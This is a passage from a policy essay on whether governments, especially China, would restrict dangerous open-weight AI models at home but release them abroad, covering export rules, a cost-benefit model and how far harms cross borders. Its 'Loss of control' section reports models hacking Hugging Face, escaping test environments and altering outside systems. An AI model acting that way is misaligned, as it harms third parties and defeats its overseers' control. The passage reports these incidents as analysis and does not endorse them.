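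Other evidence suggests the limit exists anyway. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer at the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies can't export prohibited technologies and can apply for permission only for restricted ones. According to Xinhua's account of the ministry's explanation, some of the automatic licences for biomedicine are expressly for restricted technologies. It would also be strange to prohibit a technology's export and then license it automatically. A developer therefore probably could not lawfully publish anything on the prohibited list.

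The exemption for technology that is already public must have a similar limit. Otherwise a developer could post prohibited malware technology online and then claim the exemption. The exemption presumably covers only technology that was public before the control applied, or that the developer published lawfully afterwards.

The ban's effect would depend mostly on what counts as malicious-code technology. GLM-5.3 is a general-purpose coding model that can turn some of the flaws it finds into working attacks, and Z.ai says it gained its cyber skills through extra training. If the entry covers only systems built to produce malware, GLM-5.3 is outside it and could still get an automatic licence as a restricted technology. If the entry covers any model that can write malware on request, it would stop the open release of many leading models.

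The narrow interpretation seems more likely. In one answer the spokesperson described the technology as AI "autonomously" driving the generation of malicious code, and the ministry probably wouldn't promise easy licences for open-source AI while prohibiting many of the best open models. Under this interpretation, though, the draft would prevent the export of a specialised malware tool but allow the free release of a general model with some of the same abilities. During the registration period companies decide for themselves whether the entry covers their models, and those that want to publish have a reason to read it narrowly. Huang's negative list would restrict models based on what people could do with the weights, regardless of what the developer built them for. That would avoid the problem but also block many useful models.

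### Downloads inside China

An asymmetric release policy must restrict a model at home, which an export catalogue doesn't do. Chinese users can generally get the published weights too. Cheung and Wang write that Beijing likes open weights partly because government bodies, financial firms and the military can run the models offline on confidential data, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to them. The Interim Measures of 2023 regulate public services built on the models, but they don't prevent anyone from downloading the weights.

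Foreigners who download a Chinese model therefore get nothing that China withholds from its own people for safety reasons. The draft comes close to allowing general release of open weights with some paperwork, and it applies ordinary export controls to prohibited technologies and private transfers.

This could change if China restricted a model at home. Suppose regulators decided that the successor to GLM-5.3 was too good at breaking into networks and limited it to vetted security firms, while the commerce ministry left its rules unchanged. If the developer published the weights to supply foreigners, people in China could probably get them too. Hosted access would be easier. The developer could block users in China and sell access everywhere else without a licence, because the catalogue doesn't cover hosted access and the Interim Measures don't cover services for foreigners. If the foreign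 version had the same dangerous abilities, all three conditions for an asymmetric policy would be met, since Beijing could change either set of rules. Large Chinese developers are already familiar with offering models without releasing the weights, as Alibaba and ByteDance do with some of their leading models.

### Keeping the channel open or preparing to close it

Observers have read the October draft in two ways. The more relaxed reading is that Beijing wrote the rules to let Chinese models keep spreading. Yuyuan Tantian points out that the ministry spent longer explaining what it would not control than what it would, and assures AI companies that they can operate as usual. The draft's treatment of open release fits this reading well, as do the K3 release in July and reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered quickly.

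The other reading is that Beijing is building the means to stop releases later. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the flow of models, though it is not doing so now. Under the draft, a developer of a very large model would have to apply for a licence before uploading the weights. The ministries could make that licence harder to get by revising the catalogue, which they have done several times since 2001. In the July talks, officials at least considered stricter limits, including on unreleased models. Even Yuyuan Tantian, which is otherwise reassuring, says that the new system will allow "targeted interception" of technology transfers that endanger national security.

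Both readings are probably right. A government that benefits from open release may still want the power to stop a particular model. That power would also make Beijing more responsible for what it lets through. At present, a developer's decision to publish is weak evidence of what the government wants. If each large release needed a licence, even an automatic one, officials would have the chance to look at the model first, and letting it go would count as permission.

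How much officials use that chance will depend on how automatic licensing works in practice. They normally record an export under an automatic licence without examining it, so they may learn only that a model exists and who made it. If the ministry starts asking for safety test results, or takes weeks to grant a licence it promised almost at once, it is using the draft as a real control. DeepSeek and MiniMax don't seem to have faced such demands or delays, though they only had to register.

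## Why a government might restrict at home and release abroad

The Chinese and American rules, and the European ones apart from a narrow group of products, all fall well short of an asymmetric release policy. A government could still find such a policy attractive. The argument that self-interest would lead it there has four premises:

1. Harm at home falls on the state, and most harm abroad does not.
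2. Release abroad brings the state benefits.
3. The state can keep the model out of its home market.
4. The penalty for releasing it is small.

All four are matters of degree. A simple formula shows how much of each the argument needs.

### When release pays

A self-interested government restricts a model at home if the harm it would do there, H, exceeds the benefit, B. It then gains by releasing the model abroad if:

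G > rF + l(H − B) + P

G is what the state and its companies gain from the foreign release. F is the harm the model does abroad, and r, the return share, is the fraction of F that falls on the releasing state. The leakage, l, is the extent to which the model becomes available again at home, where it does some of the net harm (H − B) that the government wanted to prevent. P is the penalty, such as sanctions by other countries.

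The values below are invented, in arbitrary units, and serve only as an illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| H | Harm at home if the model were free there | 10 |
| B | Benefit at home if the model were free there | 4 |
| G | The state's gain from foreign release | 6 |
| F | Harm abroad | 30 |
| r | Return share | 0.05 |
| l | Leakage | 0.2 |
| P | Penalty | 1 |

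This state restricts the model at home because the harm there (10) would exceed the gain (4). If it releases the model abroad, it gains 6, but 1.5 of the 30 units of harm come back to it. Leakage adds a loss of 1.2 and the penalty adds 1, for a total loss of 3.7. The state's net gain from releasing the model abroad is therefore 2.3.

Foreigners bear the remaining 28.5 units of harm. If they gain 12 from using the model, they lose 16.5 on balance, about seven times what the state gains.

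With the other values fixed, release abroad no longer benefits the government on balance if the return share exceeds about 12.7%, the penalty exceeds 3.3 or leakage exceeds about 58%. The threshold for the return share is lower for more dangerous models. If the model did 300 units of harm abroad instead of 30, the benefit would disappear once about 1.3% of that harm returned home.

The formula leaves out what foreigners gain from the model and most of the harm they suffer. If they gained more than 28.5, a state that held the model back out of self-interest would leave them worse off. So the argument shows only that a self-interested state has little reason to check whether release abroad is bad for foreigners on balance.

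### Who bears the harm

If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the government of the country where the hospital is located has to deal with the patients, the repairs and the political blame. Foreign victims can't vote out the government that allowed the release, and they would struggle to sue it. The territorial scope clauses in Chinese and European AI law are some evidence that legislators think mainly of their own public. The Z.ai engineer who saw little risk in publishing large models also considered only risks to China.

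The objection is that some of the worst harms spread beyond the country where they start. Malware can spread far beyond its first target, and foreign criminals can use the model against the country that released it. But fraud against pensioners in a language that few people at home speak may have a return share close to zero. In a pandemic that spread evenly over the world, by contrast, a state with a sixth of the world's people would suffer about a sixth of the harm, which is more than the 12.7% at which release stops benefiting the state in the example.

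The premise is therefore much stronger for some hazards than for others. Hacking has worried governments most so far, and the best evidence on its return share comes from cyberattacks that spread further than the attackers intended.

### What the state gains

China's reasons for supporting open release are unusually well documented. *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (Global Times, 2026) attributes the total in its title to an official at the industry ministry. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company's automated systems can fetch the same file many times. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) cites a study of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. In that study, Chinese open models' share of usage rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later.

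The Chinese state can benefit from this in several ways:

- **Scarce computing power.** DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Cheung and Wang argue that China makes up for some of the gap by publishing models and letting developers around the world improve them.
- **Demand for Chinese chips.** Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to open models, and the US government has little control over software that people write for Chinese chips.
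- **Standards.** Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt the models to accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules".
- **Influence in developing countries.** Cheung and Wang compare the new World AI Cooperation Organization to the development bank that China set up a decade earlier, with access to models in place of loans. Xi Jinping also pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries.

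Companies have their own reasons to release models abroad. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said that Americans wouldn't accept an API from a closed Chinese company, so openness was the only way into that market. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models and sells the cloud computing that many users need to run them. Free models also hold down the prices American labs can charge, which leaves those labs with less money to develop their next models.

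Chinese labs probably publish weights partly because they lack the chips to serve users themselves, a reason that likely matters more for start-ups than for Alibaba. Kotasthane and colleagues reject this common explanation. They cite idle capacity at Chinese cloud providers, and note that Alibaba, which has the most computing power in China, also publishes the most models. But ByteDance, which also has plenty of chips, keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed before returning to open weights with Qwen 3.8.

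It is also unclear how much money open release makes. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond DeepSeek* that developers hoped to direct users of free models to paid products, but that it was uncertain whether this would be viable in the long term. Any gain may also be temporary. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, said in March 2024 that a company with a leading model would very likely be irrational to open-source it, and that companies that were behind were more likely to do so. Moonshot has since published several models, including Kimi K3. But if Yang was right, Chinese companies will gain less from open release as they catch up and their models become more dangerous.

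A more serious objection is that most of these are reasons for releasing models everywhere. Chinese labs build on each other's published models, and Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, that Chinese factories and logistics firms use open models to collect valuable industrial data. If the government restricted a model at home, it would lose much of these benefits and much of the domestic demand for chips that run the model. It could still gain influence, spread its standards, put pressure on American prices and earn money from foreign customers. G would therefore be smaller than China's current gains suggest.

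The state may also get most of the gain by exporting a safer model. Suppose a version without the dangerous capability would bring in 4 of the 6 units in the example and do no harm. Releasing the full version instead would add only 2 units of gain, and 3.7 of harm. The argument for releasing the dangerous version works only if foreign customers value the dangerous capability itself, or if developers can't remove it without making the model much worse. Hacking may be such a case, because attack and defence skills overlap so closely.

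### Keeping the model out at home

Leakage is different from harm that returns from abroad. Harm returns when, for example, a ransomware gang in another country uses the exported model against a bank in the releasing state. Leakage means that someone inside the releasing state, such as a local gang, gets hold of the model despite the ban.

China probably has a better chance than most countries of preventing leakage. People there face layers of identity checks and surveillance online, hosted AI services are subject to rules, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity. Webster (2026) cites these facts in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* to explain why officials are unlikely to fear that dissidents will use open models to organise a revolt.

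The obstacles that dissidents face do less to stop criminals. A dissident has to reach a large audience on monitored platforms, but a hacker only has to run the model and can try to stay unnoticed. Criminals also need less hardware because they don't have to serve millions of users, and they could rent computers abroad. Once the weights are on public download sites, a home ban mostly keeps the model from law-abiding companies and people.

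The formula may therefore understate the loss from leakage, because it includes some of the home benefit of a leaked model along with the harm. If only criminals use the leaked model, the loss is closer to lH, which is 2 in the example instead of 1.2. The net gain from release would then be 1.5 instead of 2.3.

A model offered through an API is easier to keep out of the home country than one with open weights, because the developer can block domestic users. A state that wanted to protect its own public would therefore do better to allow foreign API sales than an open-weight release. Open weights bring some benefits that an API doesn't, but with much higher leakage back into the home country.

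### Who would penalise the release

In the formula, a penalty counts only if it depends on the release. US chip controls hurt China, but they apply whether or not Chinese companies publish their models, so they give Beijing no reason to stop publication. They may even encourage it, if scarce computing power is one reason the companies publish.

Few penalties so far seem to depend on how dangerous a model is. Cheung and Wang report that the United States had no legal tool for controlling the published weights of Chinese models, although by July people in Washington were discussing bans and labels based on a model's country of origin. The main American complaint has been about distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) responded in July to US threats of sanctions for "theft of US intellectual property". In September it rejected an advisory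 in which the National Security Agency, the FBI and another US agency accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026).

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, but in the same post, which Kotasthane and colleagues reproduce, he included open-weight models in the AI ecosystem that the United States supports. A Chinese company could avoid his complaint about distillation by training a dangerous model without the outputs of American models and then publishing it.

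The penalty might come later, after a disaster. Webster suggests that a cyber catastrophe involving a Chinese model could damage China's reputation, and compares this to the recriminations over the Covid pandemic. Officials have to discount this penalty because the disaster may never happen, investigators may not be able to tell which model the attackers used, and the officials who allowed the release may have left office by then. A 10% chance of a penalty of 20 is an expected penalty of 2, which isn't enough to stop the release in the example.

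### When two states both release

Suppose two states, X and Y, each have a dangerous model and restrict it at home. Each can release its model in the other's market or withhold it there too.

With the same illustrative numbers, a state gains 2.3 by releasing and loses 16.5 if the other state releases. The table lists X's result first and Y's second.

| | Y holds | Y releases |
|---|---|---|
| X holds | 0, 0 | −16.5, 2.3 |
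| X releases | 2.3, −16.5 | −14.2, −14.2 |

Both states would prefer the outcome where neither releases (0 each) to the one where both do (−14.2 each). But X does better by releasing whatever Y does. If Y doesn't release, X gets 2.3 instead of 0, and if Y does, X gets −14.2 instead of −16.5. The same is true of Y, so releasing is the dominant strategy for both states and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

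Releasing the model adds 2.3 to X's result in both columns, so Y's restraint alone can't change X's decision. Y would have to make its restraint depend on X's, or impose a penalty large enough to raise P above 3.3.

The numbers fit two equal states rather badly, because a foreign release does 30 units of harm in a country where a home release would do only 10. If a foreign release also does 10, and foreigners gain 4 from it as people at home would, each state gains 3.3 by releasing and loses 5.5 when the other releases. If both release, each ends up at −2.2, so the dilemma is milder but remains. It would be milder still if the two models had similar capabilities, because criminals in Y who already had a similar model would gain little from X's.

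A game with much higher stakes can have a better outcome. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to build superintelligence or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states consider a catastrophe bad enough compared with the advantage of winning, each has an interest in pausing, in some cases even if the other races.

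An uncontrolled superintelligence would harm the state that built it along with everyone else, whereas X bears only 5% of the harm that its model does abroad. Self-interest therefore gives a state more reason to prevent disasters that would reach everyone than to prevent ransomware and fraud abroad.

States may also overestimate what they gain from releasing a model. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a similar trap in domestic policy, where countries give up safety rules to get ahead in AI and all become more vulnerable. He argues that the advantage isn't worth much because rivals catch up within months. If the influence gained from a release fades as quickly, the true G may be too small to justify it. But governments act on the gain they expect, so overestimating it would make the dilemma worse.

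### Neglect, commerce and rivalry

A government could tolerate a dangerous release abroad out of neglect, for commercial and diplomatic gain, or because it wants a rival to suffer. In the formula, a neglectful government doesn't consider F, a commercially motivated one counts only the part of F that comes back to affect it at home, and a hostile one counts some of its rival's losses as a gain.

The release may look the same in each case, so the evidence has to come from what officials knew and which alternatives they rejected.

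Neglect is the likely explanation if nobody in government assessed the risk to foreigners, and if officials close the gap once somebody points it out. China's Interim Measures look like this kind of oversight. A government with commercial motives would know about the risk and resist safeguards that cost sales, but would not object to cheap ones. A good test for hostility is whether the government would accept an export version that sold just as well but lacked the dangerous capability, because a hostile government would have a reason to refuse. It might also warn its allies, but not its rival, about vulnerabilities that the model can find.

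Publishing weights is a clumsy way to hurt a rival, because allies and criminals at home can download them too. A government that mainly wanted to cause damage could quietly give the model to its rival's enemies. Open release is therefore weak evidence of hostility. An attempt to undercut American AI companies is commercial rivalry, even when a government encourages it for political reasons, and it does not show that China wants hackers to attack American hospitals.

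The evidence about China best fits commercial and diplomatic motives, and companies have often acted before the government. Kotasthane and colleagues found no evidence that the party-state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough, and think officials embraced open release after seeing how the world responded. Meinhardt and colleagues say the state has supported open-weight developers mostly by providing favourable conditions, including trained engineers and computing infrastructure, rather than direct subsidies. Luong sees more direction from the state, and notes that governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have put millions into open-source AI, but she considers it an open question whether China prefers this approach or adopted it out of necessity.

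### American promotion of AI exports

The United States wants many of the same benefits. In July 2025 President Trump created a programme to export American AI to allies in ready-to-use packages of infrastructure, tools and models. Selected companies get faster export licences, priority for federal credit, diplomatic support abroad and help dealing with several agencies at once, according to Phoenix Tech's *美国AI战略的悖论* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios. Cailian Press's *美国启动AI出口计划* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced the first 33 packages in November 2026.

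The AI Exports Program may promote exports less than it appears to. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The government can't count such deals among the programme's benefits.

Some American analysts want more support for open models. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) recommends it as a way to counter the influence that China hopes to gain from its own. Özcan and colleagues note that the French company Mistral AI has presented its open-weight models as a contribution to France's technological independence. So the premise that release abroad brings benefits isn't specific to China.

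These American policies aren't asymmetric, because Americans can use the models too. The government still wants to control exports. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips in November, it promised to promote American technology worldwide while keeping sensitive technology from being used against national security.

The two aims can conflict. After the June order against Anthropic's models, a person in the technology industry told Axios that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if Washington could switch it off at any time. A government that wants to sell hosted AI abroad therefore has a reason to promise not to interfere, even if a model later turns out to be dangerous. No government can switch off open weights, which makes them attractive to foreign buyers but also dangerous.

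### What might change Beijing's mind

Webster argues that, despite its reasons for openness, the Chinese government wants both development and security and hasn't decided how to balance them. In his July speech in Shanghai, Xi encouraged open source but also called for stronger risk awareness and for keeping AI secure and controllable. China's regulations on generative AI commit the state to giving development and security equal emphasis.

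Webster infers that officials didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, because they could have stopped the releases. The inference is reasonable if officials examined the models, but they could also have allowed the releases without looking closely. Webster cites a US–UK government analysis that rated the hacking abilities of recent top Chinese models well below those of the best American ones. The same analysis found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits. Officials may have thought the risk was small, or that they had time. Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans, who are about six months ahead, will probably run into any new danger first.

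Others expect Beijing to become stricter. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China may decide, as the United States did, that models approaching Mythos's capabilities are too dangerous to release, especially with open weights. In August, Kotasthane and colleagues predicted that gradual restrictions would begin around late 2028, once a few large companies dominated the Chinese market and foreign developers depended on their services. The October draft came two years earlier than they predicted, but its automatic licences for open release look more like the unsettled balance Webster describes than a decision either way.

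Webster thinks the government could change its mind after events such as attacks on Chinese systems, damage to China's reputation, or a demonstration that AI can help somebody make a dangerous pathogen. Most of these would hurt China itself. He expects officials to curb open releases only when risks they can't otherwise reduce outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. If they reason this way, foreigners are protected mainly against harms that would also reach China, so a model that mostly endangered people elsewhere could stay available for a long time.

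## Whether the harm comes back

A state that bans a dangerous model at home but lets its developer publish the weights abroad can still be harmed if copies leak back into the country or people abroad use the model against it. Download blocks and hosting rules can reduce the leakage, but not the harm done from abroad.

### Hugging Face and its Chinese substitutes

The obvious way to keep a published model out of a country is to block the sites that offer it. China already blocks Hugging Face, the American company that runs the largest site for sharing open models, although Hugging Face (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of its downloads over the past year. To open the site, people in mainland China normally need a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. *Hugging Face Blocked!* (L-Squared, 2023) found that the site had been blocked since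 at least September 12, 2023. The company confirmed the problem in *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China* (Matsakis, 2023) and said it could do little about government regulations. A later answer on the company's user forum, in *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, says that the main site is still unavailable and that the part hosting demos is probably unavailable too.

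The government has not explained the block. L-Squared thinks the most likely reason is that the site offered models that didn't comply with the Interim Measures, which had taken effect a month earlier. If so, officials were mainly worried about content.

The block has not cut Chinese users off from open models. Alibaba runs a domestic equivalent of Hugging Face, ModelScope, which carries Alibaba's Qwen models. Xinference, a program for running open models, switches to ModelScope automatically when a computer's language is Simplified Chinese. Its documentation page, *Download Sources*, also directs people who can't connect to Hugging Face to a mirror site with the same files.

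This gives Beijing largely separate distribution at home and abroad, which few governments have. A regulator could order ModelScope to remove a model and the mirror to stop serving it, while leaving the copy on Hugging Face alone. The separation may grow. After reports in August that Nvidia would buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, the company behind Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing platform, warned against depending on a single foreign site, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face* (2026).

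VPNs are the main way around the block, and they have become harder to use. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes VPN tools shutting down and heavy monitoring of the ones the state approves. But L-Squared notes that businesses and universities tend to have legal ways to use VPNs. Model weights are also harder to keep out than a news site, because one person can download them once and pass them around on a disk, while a reader has to get past the block every day to follow the news.

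Hosted American models are a useful comparison because they should be easier to keep out. Anthropic doesn't allow access from China, and the Chinese authorities also block or discourage American models. Yet academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies told reporters that they preferred Anthropic's Claude for writing code, according to WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. Users get in through VPNs, foreign phone numbers and resellers, and Qian's *How to Use Banned US Models in China* describes a trade in access on the shopping site Taobao. These users are mostly programmers who want better tools, so the police may not try very hard to stop them. The police would probably try harder with a model that officials considered dangerous, but no foreign provider would be helping them by closing accounts.

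Blocking also hurts the country that does it. L-Squared notes that China has not permanently banned GitHub, the American code-sharing site, because Chinese programmers depend on it. In late November 2026, GreatFire, which measures Chinese censorship, found interference in one of its last three conclusive tests of a GitHub page. A state that needs such sites has to leave open some of the routes by which models spread.

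### Copies, clouds and hardware

A block on one site also does little about copies elsewhere. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training. Other users had repackaged each one an average of 2.4 times, in compressed formats that ordinary computers can run. These copies are in different accounts and on other sites, so they remain when the original disappears. *Monet* (2026) also found that 69% of the image models built for harmful services and listed in one archive had at least one link to a mirrored file.

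The same research gives some reason to think that partial blocking works. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. The number of applications built on these models grew as Ollama, a tool that installs a model with one command, became easier to use, but didn't track the number of available models. If convenience matters this much, blocking the easiest sources would help.

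MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues for an American ban on open models that fail a safety review. He says people need somewhere to download the weights and somewhere to run them, and the law can reach both Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Critics reply that such a ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy compares the ban to gun control, which has improved public safety in many countries even though some criminals still get guns.

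He accepts that American law can't easily reach hosts and customers abroad, and proposes cooperation with other governments, especially China. A state with an asymmetric release policy has given up this remedy, because it can hardly ask foreign hosts to take down a model that it allowed its own developer to give them.

A government could make it harder to host a banned model at home by requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of anyone renting powerful chips and to refuse to run the model. The companies would have trouble enforcing that refusal, because customers who rent a bare machine can run whatever they like on it, and they can also rent machines abroad.

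The cost of hardware is a more reliable barrier, but only for the largest models. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than any home computer's memory can hold. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters account for 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' data. Models that small are much less capable than K3, so a state can rely on hardware costs until a small model can do what the large one did.

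### Licences that exclude whole countries

A developer can also try to keep a model out of a country through its licence. Tencent (2025) released Hunyuan Image 3.0 under a licence that does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta's use policy for Llama 4 withholds the licence from people who live in the EU and companies based there, but they may still use products that others build with the model. Both companies presumably wanted to avoid foreign AI rules.

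These licences exclude foreigners, but a developer could use the same kind of clause to exclude its home country. The state could then describe the release as for foreigners only.

The clause wouldn't keep the model out, because nothing in it prevents a download. The European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* page links straight to the weights of one of Tencent's language models. The exclusion does create doubt, though. In *Hunyuan License?*, a forum thread about Tencent's video model, an EU resident called Arunderan asks whether it is legal to put the results on YouTube or whether to avoid the model completely. A company with lawyers would probably stay away, but a fraudster wouldn't read the licence.

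Territorial exclusions also go against the trend. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Chinese developers were moving to permissive licences. Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 have standard licences that let anyone use, change and redistribute them.

### What Chinese officials can rely on

Webster thinks Chinese officials are probably right to trust their control of the domestic internet. Besides the identity checks, surveillance and hardware costs, he points to the political discipline that developers build into a model's weights, which a leaked copy retains.

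The form of that discipline is changing. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models on politically sensitive images. Two older Chinese models refused 9% and 11% of the prompts. The newest, GLM-4.6V-Flash, refused 0.1%, a lower rate than any of the non-Chinese models. The "reframing" in the title refers to answers that follow the state's framing. The usual methods for "uncensoring" a model suppress its refusals, so they may not do much to a model that gives the official line instead of refusing.

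Political controls trained into a model do little to stop someone from using it in private to write malware or grow a pathogen. Webster points out that China was already very vulnerable to sabotage and espionage by states such as the US, so a better public model may change little about the risk of cyberattacks. In his view, the danger depends on whether some group has the skill, computing power and motive to attack China and lacks only the model. He isn't sure such a group exists. Foreign ransomware gangs seem the most likely candidates, since they already have the motive and some of the skill.

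### Five hazards and how far they travel

Leakage depends on how well a state controls files and computers. The return share depends much more on the hazard.

**Forbidden speech** from abroad reaches few people in a country that filters its internet. If a model tells readers in Brazil about a subject banned in China, very few people in China will see the answer. A ban on such speech isn't a response to danger in the sense used here, but it shows the most a border can do to keep a model's output out.

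**Fraud in one language** mostly harms speakers of that language. A scheme that imitates a Hungarian bank threatens few people outside Hungary. But the model behind it can usually write in dozens of languages, so a gang can start targeting another country the same day. Fraud crosses borders often enough that, as MacCarthy notes, even the United States and China cooperate against scam centres that target Americans.

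**Cyberattacks** may or may not harm the releasing state, depending on the target. An attack on one town's water system may do all its damage there, but an attack on software used everywhere can spread to the releasing state, because its own computers have the same flaw. Anthropic used Mythos to find old vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system with users around the world. Governments' own cyber tools have harmed them before, and customers have used exported spyware against the exporter's allies.

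Before a model's release, a state can reduce the share of the harm that comes back to it. It could first let approved security teams at home use the model to find and fix flaws in the country's important systems, then allow publication abroad. That would make the policy safer for the state but not for foreigners, unless the teams shared their fixes.

The harm from **biological agents** is more likely to come back if they are contagious. A toxin, or a disease such as anthrax that doesn't pass between people, mostly harms those near the attack, while a contagious disease travels with the people it infects. MacCarthy describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, but that doesn't show that the instructions would work or that a beginner could follow them. Polio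 would do much less harm in a country that vaccinates nearly everyone. No country would have that protection against a new pathogen, and closing the border would at best delay its arrival.

**Loss of control** means an AI system does harm that nobody using it intended. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face (Wu, 2026, *OpenAI admits AI model hacked Hugging Face, Chinese open-source AI helped investigate*). Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test because of a contractor's mistake, and altered an outside company's internal systems. According to MacCarthy, Kimi K3 also escaped from its test environment but didn't break into anyone else's systems.

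In the first two cases, the models harmed outside companies that they could reach online. A model running in another country could reach the releasing state's systems in the same way, except where a national firewall blocked it. If the model's weights are open, no developer can switch off every copy. An isolated intrusion might do little harm, but a system that nobody could shut down would threaten every country.

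| Hazard | How far a border contains it | How the harm returns | Temptation to release only abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden speech | Almost entirely, with a filtered internet | VPNs, travellers | Strong, but the ban isn't about danger |
| Fraud in one language | Well, until gangs switch languages | New schemes aimed at home | Strong |
| Cyberattack on a local system | Fairly well | Shared suppliers, attackers who pick new targets | Fairly strong |
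| Cyberattack through common software | Poorly | The same flaw in home systems | Weaker, unless home systems get fixes first |
| Toxin or non-contagious disease | Well | A separate attack at home | Fairly strong |
| Contagious disease | Hardly at all | Travel | Weak |
| Loss of control, single intrusion | Poorly | Internet connections | Moderate |
| Loss of control, no shutdown possible | Not at all | Everywhere at once | Very weak |

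### Where self-interest protects foreigners

A self-interested state is most tempted to tolerate the export of a dangerous model when the harm stays in the country where it occurs. When the harm can spread across borders, a ban at home also becomes less useful. If a terrorist abroad can use the model to start a pandemic, banning its use at home removes only some of the places where the pandemic could begin.

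General-purpose models complicate this because they carry several hazards, and a developer can't publish weights that help only with Hungarian fraud. Suppose a model is expected to do 28 units of harm abroad through fraud, of which 1% returns, and 2 units through contagious disease, of which a sixth returns. The home state then suffers 0.28 units from the fraud and 0.33 from the disease. A small chance of a pandemic can matter more to a selfish government than a large and certain amount of fraud.

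That gives foreigners some protection against the fraud too, if the government holds the model back. But they lose that protection if the developer finds a way to remove only the biological knowledge. The safer model would be better for everyone, but the government would have less reason to stop its release, and the fraud would go ahead.

### Closed and open societies

China's controls suggest that a closed society could release dangerous models into open ones and be fairly safe from the consequences, while an open society would not have that protection.

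Open economies readily adopt foreign model weights. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) cites a study of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August. Chinese models were the basis for 49.3% of them, up from 1.2% in 2023. Singapore's national AI programme has also built a model on Qwen (Cheung and Wang). China's Ministry of State Security, by contrast, warns against foreign AI (TechRadar, *The great AI Irony*). A dangerous Chinese model could be in use in Seoul within hours, while a Korean one would face several obstacles before reaching ordinary users in Shanghai.

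The inequality is largest for speech and for crimes that need domestic platforms or bank accounts, because surveillance helps most there. It is much smaller for cyberattacks from abroad. Chinese companies run much of the same software as everyone else, and a firewall that stops citizens from reading foreign websites isn't designed to stop skilled intruders. Surveillance may help a government trace infections, but it can't keep a contagious disease out for long.

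Open models also help defenders. Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model. A closed state that restricts its best models at home also keeps them from its own hospitals and small firms, unless it lets them apply for access. Defenders in the countries that receive the release can download the models.

A small open economy that tried the same policy would see nearly total leakage of open weights, because it has no national firewall and its people use the same download sites as everyone else. In the earlier example, leakage above about 58% made release a loss, but that example assumed a large home market. If harm and benefit at home are only a tenth as large (1 and 0.4), total leakage does the state a net harm of 0.6 units, and its developer can still earn 6 by selling to the whole world.

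The small state's share of global harm is tiny too. A country of 6 million people has less than a thousandth of the world's population, so if a moderate harm spread evenly, almost all of it would fall on other countries. Self-interest would restrain such a state less than it restrains China, which would suffer about a sixth of the harm. Size stops mattering when the harm is catastrophic. A pandemic that killed one person in a hundred worldwide would kill one in a hundred there as well, and no amount of export income would make up for those deaths.

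The small state could therefore gain from releasing a dangerous model, but its home ban would have little effect. With open weights, it can only stop the release or let everyone have the model, including its own people. If the developer hosted the model instead, the state could allow access abroad while restricting it at home. Some people at home would still get in through resellers, as they do in China, but the developer could close their accounts when it found them.

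## Whether someone else would release it anyway

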